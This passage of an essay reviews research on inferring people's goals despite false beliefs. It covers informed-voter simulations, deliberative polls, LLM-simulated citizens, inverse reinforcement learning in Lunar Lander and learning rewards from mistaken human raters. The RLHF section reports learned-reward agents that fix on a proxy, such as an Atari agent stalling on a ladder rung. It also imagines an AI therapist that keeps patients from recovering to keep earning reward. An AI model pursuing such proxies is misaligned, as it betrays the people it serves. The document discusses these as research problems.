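Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may still do badly on other kinds. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) recalls that leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics in 2026, and that AI solved one within months.

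Belief correction also needs forecasts of what each action would lead to, and these are less proven. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved since then but were probably still behind the best people. An AI forecaster doesn't have to refund anyone's bets, so it can estimate a policy's effect under a thousand different combinations of background conditions, which would take a human team far too long. Comparing cases that differ only in the policy would then bring the forecast closer to a causal one. To test how well this works, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision, and see what difference it makes. The researchers hope to learn how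 much accuracy forecasters lose on causal questions compared with ordinary ones, although real policies are harder to predict than a game.

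## How voters would vote if they knew more

Even a government with excellent forecasts has to find out what its citizens want, and votes are a poor guide to that if voters have the facts wrong. Political scientists have therefore tried to estimate how an electorate would vote if it knew more. Their best-known method does this without informing anyone, by assuming that people who know little about politics would, if they learned more, vote like well-informed people of the same age, income, religion and so on.

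Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied this method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He used data from the National Election Studies, academic surveys of how people voted. The interviewers also rated how well informed each person seemed, from "very low" to "very high". According to a set of reading notes, *bartels 1996 uninformed votes* (2007), Bartels turned these ratings into scores of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.

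### Giving everyone the top score

Call person i's score Iᵢ, and let xᵢₖ stand for the person's social characteristics, such as age, income or union membership. The model has the form

P(i votes Republican) = Φ( Σ [Iᵢβₖ + (1 − Iᵢ)γₖ] xᵢₖ )

summed over the characteristics k. The number γₖ measures how characteristic k affects the vote of someone who knows nothing about politics, and βₖ measures how it affects the vote of someone fully informed. Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes people reported. The researcher then sets I to 1 for everybody, leaves their characteristics alone, and calculates their votes again. Nobody in the survey scored 1, so the "fully informed" voter is a slight extrapolation from the best-informed respondents.

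Suppose an electorate is half renters and half homeowners. Renters all score 0.2 for knowledge, with γ = 0.25 and β = −0.84. Homeowners all score 0.5, with γ = 0 and β = 0.52. For a renter, the sum in the formula is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (−0.84), or about 0.03, which Φ turns into 51%. (To estimate β and γ, a real survey would need renters and homeowners at several levels of knowledge.)

| | Republican vote now | Republican vote if fully informed |
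|---|---|---|
| Renters | 51% | 20% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone | 56% | 45% |

The Republican wins the actual election but would lose if voters were better informed. The average voter's probability of voting Republican changes by about 20 points, but the Republican's share of the total vote changes by only 11, because renters and homeowners move in opposite directions. A model in which knowledge affects everyone the same way would not capture these opposite shifts.

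Bartels found that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. In a later essay, *The Irrational Electorate*, he describes actual votes as about halfway between informed votes and coin flips. Many of the errors cancelled out, but the popular vote still differed from the informed result by three points on average, enough to swing a close election. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have done with informed voters. Democrats also did better, but by a smaller margin.

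Optimists about democracy often cite a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which implies that a large group can be right even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The theorem requires people to make their mistakes independently, but Bartels objects that millions of voters may see the same advertisement or misunderstand the same fact. After sharks killed four people off New Jersey in 1916, President Woodrow Wilson lost as much as 10% of his expected vote in the towns where the attacks happened. Counting more votes from those towns would not have corrected the error.

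Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, ran a similar simulation for policy opinions, using more than forty questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. Althaus measured knowledge by answers to factual questions about politics rather than by the interviewer's impression. The study found that opinion polls often misrepresent the mix of views in a society because people know little on average and some social groups know much less than others.

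His 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, reports how opinions shift when a simulation makes everyone equally informed. The simulated public approves less of presidents and Congress, and is less hawkish and less isolationist. It is also less conservative on social issues and equal rights, but more conservative on morality, the environment and how government should operate. This mixture doesn't match either American party's programme, so the simulation isn't simply giving people the opinions of Democrats or Republicans, though it could still be giving them the opinions of people who enjoy following politics.

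### Knowledge and hidden values

The renters provide a precise example of that worry. Suppose some of them are egalitarians, who vote Republican 10% of the time, and the rest vote Republican 60% of the time, however much either group knows. Suppose also that egalitarians find politics more interesting, and make up 18% of the renters who score 0.2 for knowledge and 80% of those who know everything. The Republican vote is then 51% among the less informed renters and 20% among the fully informed, as in the table. Someone using Bartels's method would conclude that information turns renters against the Republicans, even though teaching them about politics would not change any of their votes.

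Two renters of the same age and income vote differently, and the data don't show whether they disagree about the facts or want different things. This is Wei Dai's problem on the scale of an electorate. A survey question about equality would resolve this case, but researchers can't ask about every value that might correlate with knowledge.

The hardest case is party loyalty, which Bartels left out of his model because it may itself result from what people know. If a man is a Republican because he is wrong about who would raise his taxes, comparing him only with better-informed Republicans would hide the effect of his mistake. But if he is a Republican because of his values, leaving his party out would mistake the effect of those values for an effect of ignorance. Sekhon found in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* that Bartels's information effects disappear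 when the model includes party and ideology. They also disappear under a statistical method that gives less weight to voters whose choices the model predicts very badly.

Sekhon's own solution was to follow the same people over time. Several American surveys had interviewed their respondents more than once, so Sekhon could match people whose knowledge had changed with others whose knowledge hadn't. The matched people had the same party and previous vote, and gave similar answers to the other questions in the first interview. In 1980, those whose knowledge rating changed between January and June were 11 percentage points more likely to have changed their voting intention by September. By the November election, Sekhon found no significant difference. As people learned where Ronald Reagan stood on the issues, they tended to move towards him, and less informed voters later did the same. In Mexico's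 2000 election, by contrast, differences between more and less informed voters lasted until polling day.

This is better evidence about the effect of learning than a comparison of different people at one moment, although something else may have happened to those who learned. The matching addresses a narrower question than Bartels asked, namely what happens when one person learns more while the campaign goes on as before. If everybody became well informed, candidates and newspapers would behave differently too, and Sekhon knows of no way to estimate the result from survey data. Sekhon doesn't claim that American voters choose as they would with perfect information, and allows that attentive and inattentive people may make the same mistakes.

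### Knowing about politics and being right

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk came closer to belief correction. As Bartels describes their work on the same elections, they took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given, then worked out which candidate suited that voter best. About 70% of people had voted for that candidate. The other 30% had apparently made a mistake by their own standards, and Lau and Redlawsk could conclude this without assuming that those voters would come to think like someone else.

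Bartels replies that the opinions Lau and Redlawsk held fixed may also contain mistakes. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had risen during Reagan's eight years, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. A voter who rates Reagan poorly for that reason is like Fred putting a value of 8 on box A, because what looks like a preference includes a false belief.

Errors like this are often most common among people who know a lot about politics, perhaps because they pay more attention to their own party's leaders. This is also a problem for Bartels's simulation, because giving everyone the top score for knowledge may make some of their beliefs less accurate. Someone can know which party controls the Senate and still be badly wrong about inflation. Belief correction needs accurate probabilities for what each candidate would do in office, which a political quiz doesn't test.

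*Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) offers a way to calculate how an election would go under complete information without measuring what voters know or assuming a formula for who is informed. Researchers who use it don't have to choose between quizzes and interviewers' ratings, but they still have to infer what people want from how they voted.

### Informing people and asking again

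The most direct approach is to give real people the information. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, cite experiments in which publicly available facts changed how people voted. Such changes may not last. Bartels describes a race for governor of Texas in which a large advertising campaign raised a candidate's support by seven points one day after the advertisements ran, but had no discernible effect two days later. The effects of balanced information may last longer than those of an advertisement, but the opinion someone gives just after reading a leaflet may still change before they vote.

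In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give the participants balanced information, bring them together to question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the panel's results at three points, counting only people who had chosen a side. Support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The panel recommended resuming construction.

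Critics of deliberation can object that three days of discussion may change what people want as well as what they believe. Someone who switches sides after meeting a family who live beside a reactor may have learned something about the risk, started to care more about that family, or just wanted to agree with the people at their table. If the discussion changes what participants want, they resemble the people in Yudkowsky's proposal who "had grown up farther together", and their votes don't show what they wanted before.

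The Korean figures are weak evidence for this objection, because support for resuming rose by 2.3 points during the information stage and fell by 0.1 during the discussion. But many people could have changed their values in opposite directions without changing the total. The percentages also leave out undecided people, and the last survey was taken at the end of the session, so it can't show whether anyone held the same view a year later. A better test would ask participants before and after how likely they think an accident is, and separately how much cheaper electricity would have to be for them to accept a given risk of one. If only the first answer changed, the session would have corrected their beliefs.

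Camara, Immorlica and Lucier propose using payments to encourage people to become informed. Members of a citizens' committee first predict how the committee will vote, with large rewards for accuracy, and then vote. Suppose one member knows little about a planned bypass but expects it to affect her neighbours much as it affects her. She can improve her prediction by finding out what the bypass would do for her, and can then vote on the basis of what she learns. A trader in futarchy would bet on what the bypass will achieve, whereas she bets on other people's votes.

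Members don't need to discuss the decision, so they have less chance to change one another's values. Camara and colleagues prove that, with a large enough committee, a more general version of the scheme almost always picks the best option if the members respond to the rewards in a favourable way. Otherwise it does at least as well as choosing based on what everyone knew beforehand. But the theory assumes the organiser can spend any amount of money, and the simple version with ordinary majority voting needs stronger assumptions.

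### Asking simulated citizens

Language models could make all this much cheaper if they could predict what informed citizens would say. So far, researchers have mostly tested how well models match people's current opinions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated people, lists studies that compare models' answers with existing opinion surveys. In one, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with the views of 60 demographic groups. A model that matched the surveys perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes too, just as a program trained on patients' choices can copy their false beliefs about resuscitation.

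Jang and colleagues compared simulated citizens with the real Shin-Kori panel. They created 498 agents with each of six language models, including GPT-6-sol. They gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person from the first survey. The agents gave their opinions, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

| Share who wanted to resume construction | Real panel | Range across the six models |
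|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After receiving information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

In five of the six models, reading the summaries lowered support for the reactors, while the real panel's support rose slightly. After the debates, a majority of agents in each model favoured halting construction. The models had already learned what the real panel recommended, so Jang and colleagues repeated the test with an invented name for the plant, but no model came more than two points closer to the real result. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents had no experts to question and much less time than the panel, but that can't explain why their starting opinions were wrong.

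In the debates, agents answered one another's arguments and often changed sides. To test whether the discussion caused these changes, Jang and colleagues had the same agents speak for three rounds without seeing what anyone else said. The final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine points. In another test, they showed agents an argument against their current position and varied its stated source. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own from its previous turn, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

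Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for real people to consider. Their agents produced varied reasons on both sides, but the researchers could not check whether Korean citizens would make the same arguments, because the available surveys record people's opinions and not their reasons.

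## A landing game: inferring a player's mistaken physics

A player's moves in a game can show what the player believes, which a survey answer rarely does, if an observer knows what the player is trying to do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to build an early machine implementation of belief correction. Their players steer a small spacecraft towards a landing site in the game Lunar Lander, and mostly crash. Earlier researchers usually attributed such failures to random slips or to a known bias such as procrastination. Reddy and colleagues assume that players choose nearly the best actions for the physics they believe in, and that this physics is wrong. A game's dynamics are the rules by which actions change its state, and a player's internal dynamics are what the player believes those rules to be.

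Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already written a program that infers false beliefs and preferences together. In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. They may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the short route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability. When 40 people wrote explanations of the same walk, their three most plausible kinds matched the program's. But a few walks are often not enough to tell which explanation is right. Reddy and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by giving their program the goal.

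### From moves to beliefs

Let Q(s,a) be the total reward that a player expects from taking action a in state s and then playing on. Reddy and colleagues assume that the player takes that action with probability

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b)

summed over all the available actions b. Under this "softmax" rule, better actions are more likely, but slips still happen. If one of two actions is better by 3 points, the player picks it about 95% of the time.

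The soft Bellman equation ties these values to the player's beliefs:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

T(s′|s,a) is the probability the player gives to ending up in state s′, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. V(s′), the value of playing on from s′, equals log Σ exp Q(s′,b). The sum over s′ has the same form as Fred's expected utility, with T in place of his credences.

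Suppose the game is one move from its end, a soft landing is worth 4, and a crash is worth 0. A player thinks that a short burn of the engine has a 90% chance of a soft landing and a long burn has a 10% chance. By those beliefs, the short burn is worth 3.6 and the long one 0.4, so the player chooses the short burn about 96% of the time. But gravity is stronger than the player thinks, so the real chances are 20% and 80%. Someone who knew this would choose the short burn only 8% of the time. An observer who knows that landing is worth 4, and who sees 96 short burns in 100 attempts, can infer that the player thinks a short burn has about a 90% chance of a soft landing.

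A whole landing takes many moves, and the value of each state depends on the states that may follow, so a computer has to search for the answer. It looks for the action values and believed dynamics that minimise

Σ −log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

The first sum covers the moves that players made, and it is small when the model gives those moves high probability. In the second sum, which is weighted by ρ, δ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. This sum is small when the action values follow from the known rewards and the dynamics the player believes in. Fitting the model to what happened after each move wouldn't work here, because that would recover the real physics, and the player was expecting something else.

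### Why the program needs the goal

If the observer doesn't know what a landing is worth to the player, the 96 short burns have other explanations. A player who values landing at 8 and gives the short burn a 70% chance of success would make the same choices. So would someone who wants to crash, values a landing at −4, and thinks the short burn has a 10% chance of producing one. If all three players learn the real odds, the two who want to land should switch to the long burn, and the one who wants to crash should not. This is a simple example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour fits any goal. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle learn from players with unknown goals, but that in practice not knowing the goals usually makes the players' beliefs too difficult to learn correctly.

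The observer also has to know that the player cares about landing and not about the burns themselves. Someone who simply enjoys a short burn at 3.6 and a long one at 0.4 would also make the same choices, and no news about gravity should change them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this problem. Take any function h of the state, and replace the reward with

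R(s,a) + γ Σ h(s′) T(s′|s,a) − h(s).

The player's choices stay the same under the dynamics T but can differ under any others, just as Anna and Ben should choose differently once they learn the real chance of rain.

Even if the program knows the player's goal, it cannot work out the player's beliefs from a single landing site, because it could explain every move by supposing that the player thinks all the buttons lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, and assume that the player has the same beliefs in all of them. If the landing site moves and the player presses a different button, the player must think that the buttons do different things.

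Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. We can do the same for the grid of 49 squares and four buttons that Reddy and colleagues used in their simulations. For each square and button, a player could spread their credence over 49 possible next squares in any way, which takes 48 numbers to describe, or 9,408 for the whole grid. Play on one task shows only how often the player presses each button on each square, which gives 147 numbers, and even 49 tasks give only 7,203.

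Reddy and colleagues can narrow this down by assuming that the believed physics resembles the real physics:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ T_real(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that someone who presses a in state s means to do what b really does. Under this model, a player can believe that the left button moves them up, but not that it carries them across the board. The beliefs can now be described with only 588 numbers, which four tasks could in principle determine. In Lunar Lander, the program chose among 100 random variations on the game's physics, which similarly restricted the possible beliefs.

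### Learning goals and beliefs together

There is a case for estimating people's goals and their beliefs about the dynamics together. A referee for the machine-learning conference NIPS suggested, in a published report on *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), that people who badly misunderstand the dynamics will usually adapt their goals too. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Herman, Gindele and colleagues had already proposed a method that searches for the rewards, believed dynamics and real dynamics that together make the recorded moves and their results most likely. Their main aim was to learn from less data, and their experiments, according to Reddy and colleagues, treated the believed and real dynamics as identical.

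Reddy and colleagues tested a version that let the two differ. On a grid with scrambled buttons, this version recovered rewards better than chance but much worse than their own method, which first learned the player's beliefs from tasks with known goals. The comparison shows how much those tasks help, but it leaves open what to do when nobody knows a person's goals in any task.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended simultaneous estimation to more complex simulated control tasks. They add a number, λ, for how accurate they expect the demonstrator's beliefs to be, but say it helps only "to some extent" in telling high rewards from falsely optimistic beliefs. Their method is most robust when they assume the demonstrator's beliefs are very accurate and so need little correction. Economists often go further and assume that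 people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. It makes rewards easier to recover, but it rules out the mistakes that belief correction is meant to fix.

### Helping the player land

Once the program has learned the player's beliefs, it treats each button press as an attempt to reach a particular next state, so it doesn't need information about where the player wants to land. If a player makes a short burn, expecting to slow to a gentle fall, the program fires whichever thruster will come closest to producing that fall. Formally, it compares the probability distribution of results the player expects with the real distribution for each action, and takes the action for which the two differ least.

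This is narrower than belief correction as applied to Fred, because it preserves the player's next step and not the final goal. If a player dives steeply because they wrongly believe they can brake easily later, the program will help them dive. Full correction would infer the player's final goal and plan the whole descent with the real physics.

Reddy and colleagues tried something closer to this in simulation. Their simulated players were wrong about what each button did on a grid, where pressing "left" might move them down. A standard method that assumed the players understood the controls learned the wrong rewards. When Reddy and colleagues gave the same method the beliefs their algorithm had learned, it recovered accurate rewards. The algorithm learned beliefs more accurately when it had more training tasks or when the buttons were scrambled the same way on every square. In another simulation,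 a player who believed there was no inertia steered a point and kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The algorithm correctly identified this belief, and with help the player moved almost directly to the target.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with each of nine possible landing sites treated as a separate task. Each played 45 games with help and 45 without, and Reddy and colleagues varied which came first so that practice wouldn't favour either. With help, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). If the help made no difference, results this strong would occur less than once in 10,000 studies. The players also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7.

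| Average agreement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The difference for "my actions" is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference for "my intended actions" is not. Players seem to have felt that the program understood what they meant, even though it could replace their button presses with different ones. They also felt that they understood the physics better, perhaps because the lander now behaved more as they expected.

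The learned physics ran more slowly than the real game, which fits how players flew, as if gravity were weaker than it was. The program learned this mainly as an error the group shared. It helped each player using a model trained on earlier players' unassisted games, and Reddy and colleagues later checked that each player's own games produced the same model. The error was also simple, because game speed mattered far more than the other six settings that governed the physics. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated beliefs would need better restrictions than the ones they used.

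### False beliefs or slow fingers?

Another NIPS referee asked, about the grid experiments, whether people might understand the controls but choose badly because they have to act in real time. This concern is even stronger for Lunar Lander, where a player who knows how fast the lander falls but can't react quickly enough may fly just like someone who believes it falls slowly. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much mental effort.

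The help could work in either case, since it moves the lander where the player was trying to send it. But telling a slow player the true speed would achieve nothing, and the learned physics would not be that player's belief. The study also compared the program only with unassisted play. With help, the lander moved 30% more slowly on average, and players made 84 actions a minute instead of 18. A cruder program that slowed every descent might have produced some of the same benefit.

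If the assumption about how people choose is wrong, the inferred goals may be wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have since worked out exactly which departures from each standard model of choice lead to faulty conclusions about rewards. Researchers still need evidence about how their players actually choose.

### Later work

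Professional tennis is a case outside the laboratory where the player's goal is known. Rawat and Rust explain that if we assume a server wants only to win the game, and place some further restrictions on their beliefs, we can infer how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used records of real matches to calculate the best serving strategy for each player. For most elite servers, this strategy significantly raised the calculated probability of winning. Unlike gravity, opponents might adapt if they noticed the change.

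Other researchers have tried to correct the person's beliefs instead of their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* treats a player's beliefs as fixed, but people learn as they play. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each new observation changes someone's idea of how a robot moves. They used it to teach people to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. The arm exaggerated its drift at first, which made the problem easier to notice. In a study of ten people, all with technical backgrounds, participants' steering approached the optimal steering faster with this teaching than without it (p = 0.001). Tian and colleagues couldn't observe beliefs directly, so they took better steering as evidence that people understood the arm better.

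*Assisted Perception* (2020) takes a third approach and alters what users see, so that their biased interpretation leads them to the right conclusion. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot infer what a human teammate believes about a changing household, and used the result to decide how to assist. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a robot uses explanations to bring its own and its user's understanding of the situation closer together. Explaining leaves the decision with the user, who can also point out when the robot has the facts wrong.

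*AToM* (2025), a paper on predicting how people move around robots, criticises an earlier method for correcting an operator's beliefs. It objects that the method assumes a true model for the person to approach, when no such model exists. This seems mistaken for a robot arm's drift, which has a real size that anyone can measure. The objection is stronger when the robot tries to change what people want. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person is steering an object towards one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot steers them towards the tray with room, which Tian and colleagues model as changing the person's goal. They concede in a footnote that one could also say the goal stays the same and only the subgoal changes. On that description, the person always wanted to put the object down somewhere it would fit, and was wrong about which tray that was.

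## Raters with false beliefs: learning goals from human comparisons

In the landing game, researchers knew the goal and had to infer the player's beliefs. Developers who train AI systems on human judgements want to infer people's goals, and false beliefs make this harder. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows a human rater two samples of a system's behaviour, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a robot at work, and asks which is better. A program then looks for a reward function that makes the rater's choices likely, and the developer trains the system to earn as much of that reward as possible. Developers usually assume that the rater scores each sample and then chooses by the same softmax rule as the landing-game players, usually but not always picking the sample with the higher score.

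A clip usually stops before the outcome is clear. Someone comparing clips of two unfinished chess games will think about who is going to win. If they have false beliefs about chess, they may choose the losing position, and the program receives only their choice.

### A robot that walks away from the treasure

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate the problem with the example of a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A the robot takes one step away from the treasure, to the left-hand edge of a grid. In clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. A rater who understands the grid chooses B. But suppose the rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right. This rater chooses clip A, because it seems to show a short cut.

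Suppose the grid is a row of seven squares, with the robot on square 2 and the treasure on square 7. Each step costs 1 and reaching the treasure earns 10. Clip A ends on square 1 and clip B on square 4. The mistaken rater thinks the robot ends one step from the treasure in clip A and three steps away in clip B, so A scores −1 + (10 − 1) = 8 and B scores −2 + (10 − 3) = 5. A rater who knows about the wall thinks square 1 is six steps from the treasure, so A scores −1 + (10 − 6) = 3 and B still scores 5.

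Both raters want the same thing, so a program should learn the same reward function from each. Whether it does depends on the formula it uses to interpret their choices.

| Score | Formula | What the program learns from the mistaken rater |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s,a) | Square 1 is good in itself |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] | Walking into the left-hand wall is good |
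| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s,a) + V(final state) | The treasure is good, and the rater expects to get there soon from square 1 |

Partial return, the standard choice, adds up only the rewards within the clip. The program therefore has to attribute the rater's preference for A to something in the clip, most obviously arriving at square 1. It also makes a wrong inference from a rater with correct beliefs, who chooses B even though B takes an extra step. That choice suggests that the squares near the treasure are rewarding.

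Cumulative advantage scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. Q(s,a) has the same meaning as in the landing game, and V(s) is here the value of the best action in state s. The mistaken rater thinks stepping left is the best action, so A scores 0 and B scores −3. These scores correctly predict the rater's choice, but the program must then use the real layout of the grid to work back from advantages to rewards. On square 1, the rater still thinks stepping left is best. In the real grid that step only bumps the robot into the wall, so the program assigns a large reward to hitting the wall.

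Marklund and Van Roy favour bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate V of the reward still to come. The program learns r and V together, and V doesn't have to be accurate. The rater's preference for A then shows up as a high V for square 1 without changing r. A developer can discard V and plan with r and the real layout, which is belief correction. To separate r from V, the program can use pairs of clips that end on the same square. V is then the same for both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips.

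### Wanting the queen

A chess rater who cares only about winning will often prefer clips in which the system captures the opponent's queen, because that makes a win more likely. If the program assumes that the rater compares clips by partial return, it may conclude that capturing queens is worthwhile for its own sake. The trained system could then pass up checkmate to take the queen, or let the opponent promote pawns to queens so that it can capture those too.

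This rater has no false beliefs. The program has simply mistaken a means for an end, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. They write the learned reward function r̂ as a mixture,

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV

where c and k only change the scale. β is 0 if the program has learned the right rewards, and 1 if it has learned how promising each state is instead.

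Their example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the system to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay, or move on to the goal, which is worth M, and then return to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. Always moving on earns an average of about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the program wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1. Staying there forever earns 1 per step under the learned rewards, while moving on earns only about 0.21. A system trained on these rewards stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed β above zero if M is large enough and ε small enough.

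They also prove that the standard method can produce the most extreme confusion, in which r̂ equals V plus a constant. This happens if raters choose by bootstrapped return, but the program assumes partial return and learns only from single steps that start in the same state. In the example above, it leads to the worst outcome whenever M is greater than about 1.01, even if the rater's V is exactly right.

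The danger is greatest when the system can rarely repeat the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues ran no experiments, but they describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. The trained agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose treatment involves resisting a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. A system that earned reward for each short success might keep a patient at one minute indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues concede that real reward functions probably won't be exact mixtures of r and V, so the theorems don't apply directly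 to cases like these.

### The Alignment Theorem

Bootstrapped return avoids this confusion if raters really choose in the way it assumes. Marklund and Van Roy give a theoretical reason to think they might. Raters can compare clips, but a developer needs to know which complete futures they prefer, and nobody can watch an endless future. Their Alignment Theorem connects the two using a pair of axioms:

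- **Reward representation.** Some reward function r expresses the rater's preferences among futures, including gambles between futures. The rater prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward, with later rewards counting as much as earlier ones.
- **Alignment.** The rater imagines some way for events to continue after a clip, which covers both what the system will do and how the world will respond. They prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they prefer A plus its imagined continuation to B plus its own. In the imagined future, the starting point must make no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

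These imply that bootstrapped return, with some r and V, fits all the rater's choices between clips. They also imply that any r that fits those choices when paired with some V correctly expresses the rater's preferences among complete futures. Both results hold even if the future the rater imagines is entirely wrong.

To prove that such an r and V exist, we subtract from each step's reward the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. The remaining rewards add up to a finite total, even over an endless future. Part of this total is earned during the clip and the rest afterwards. The part earned afterwards depends only on the state in which the clip ends, so it can serve as V. The rater's beliefs affect both V and the average, but subtracting the same number from every step doesn't change which future is better, so the rater's goal stays the same.

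The rest of the proof shows that no rival reward function fits the same choices. Suppose two candidates, rescaled so that both give the best step 1 and the worst step 0, give some other step different values, 0.7 and 0.5. If the rater compares a very long clip that repeats this step with an equally long clip of 60% best steps and 40% worst steps that ends in the same state, the first candidate scores the repeated step higher and the second scores the mixture higher, so they can't both fit the rater's choice.

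Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the opposite side. The raters compared short random clips, and the program recovered the same reward function from each rater's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers multiplied one rater's V by 2, 4 or 8, learning became much slower because expectations about the future outweighed the rewards in the clips. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended on the same square. But the researchers had programmed the raters to choose by bootstrapped return, so the experiment doesn't show that people choose this way.

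### Irreversible events and other gaps

Marklund and Van Roy assume reward representation without arguing for it. Under this axiom, the value of a step depends only on the current state and action. A rater who wants a robot to apologise only if it has broken something doesn't fit, unless the description of the state includes the robot's past. Adding the past is always possible, but it gives the program far more states to learn about. The axiom also requires a stable ranking, and the lung cancer respondents who switched treatments when the wording changed may not have had one.

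The requirement that early events have only temporary effects is more restrictive. Suppose a rater believes that a car that goes over a cliff is lost for good, and that every later day is worse without it. The long run then depends on whether the car crashed, and no finite V can express how much worse the crash is. A rater who believes someone will eventually replace the car satisfies the axiom, but if that takes years, V will be very low after a crash, and the experiments suggest that learning will be slow. Marklund and Van Roy use imaginary states to extend the axiom to raters who ignore the future completely, but V must still be finite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover raters who expect permanent losses, whose goals a developer would particularly want to get right.

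Like Savage's theorem, this one requires preferences about impossible things. A clip that repeats one step a thousand times may show something the robot cannot do, such as stepping from square 2 to square 3 over and over without going back. In practice, the program can avoid these clips by using how often a rater picks each option to measure how strongly they prefer it.

The most serious gap is that people may not choose by bootstrapped return. If a clip shows the robot stepping left from square 1, hitting the wall and staying where it is, a rater who judges by results will see a wasted step, but one who judges by actions may still think the robot did the right thing. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their own method also learns to reward walking into the wall if raters choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. There is some evidence that people judge this way. Marklund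 and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that people's feedback often reflects how good an action was compared with the best one. The theorem avoids Wei Dai's objection, that choices fit many pairs of beliefs and values, only by assuming how raters combine the two.

### What raters expect of the system

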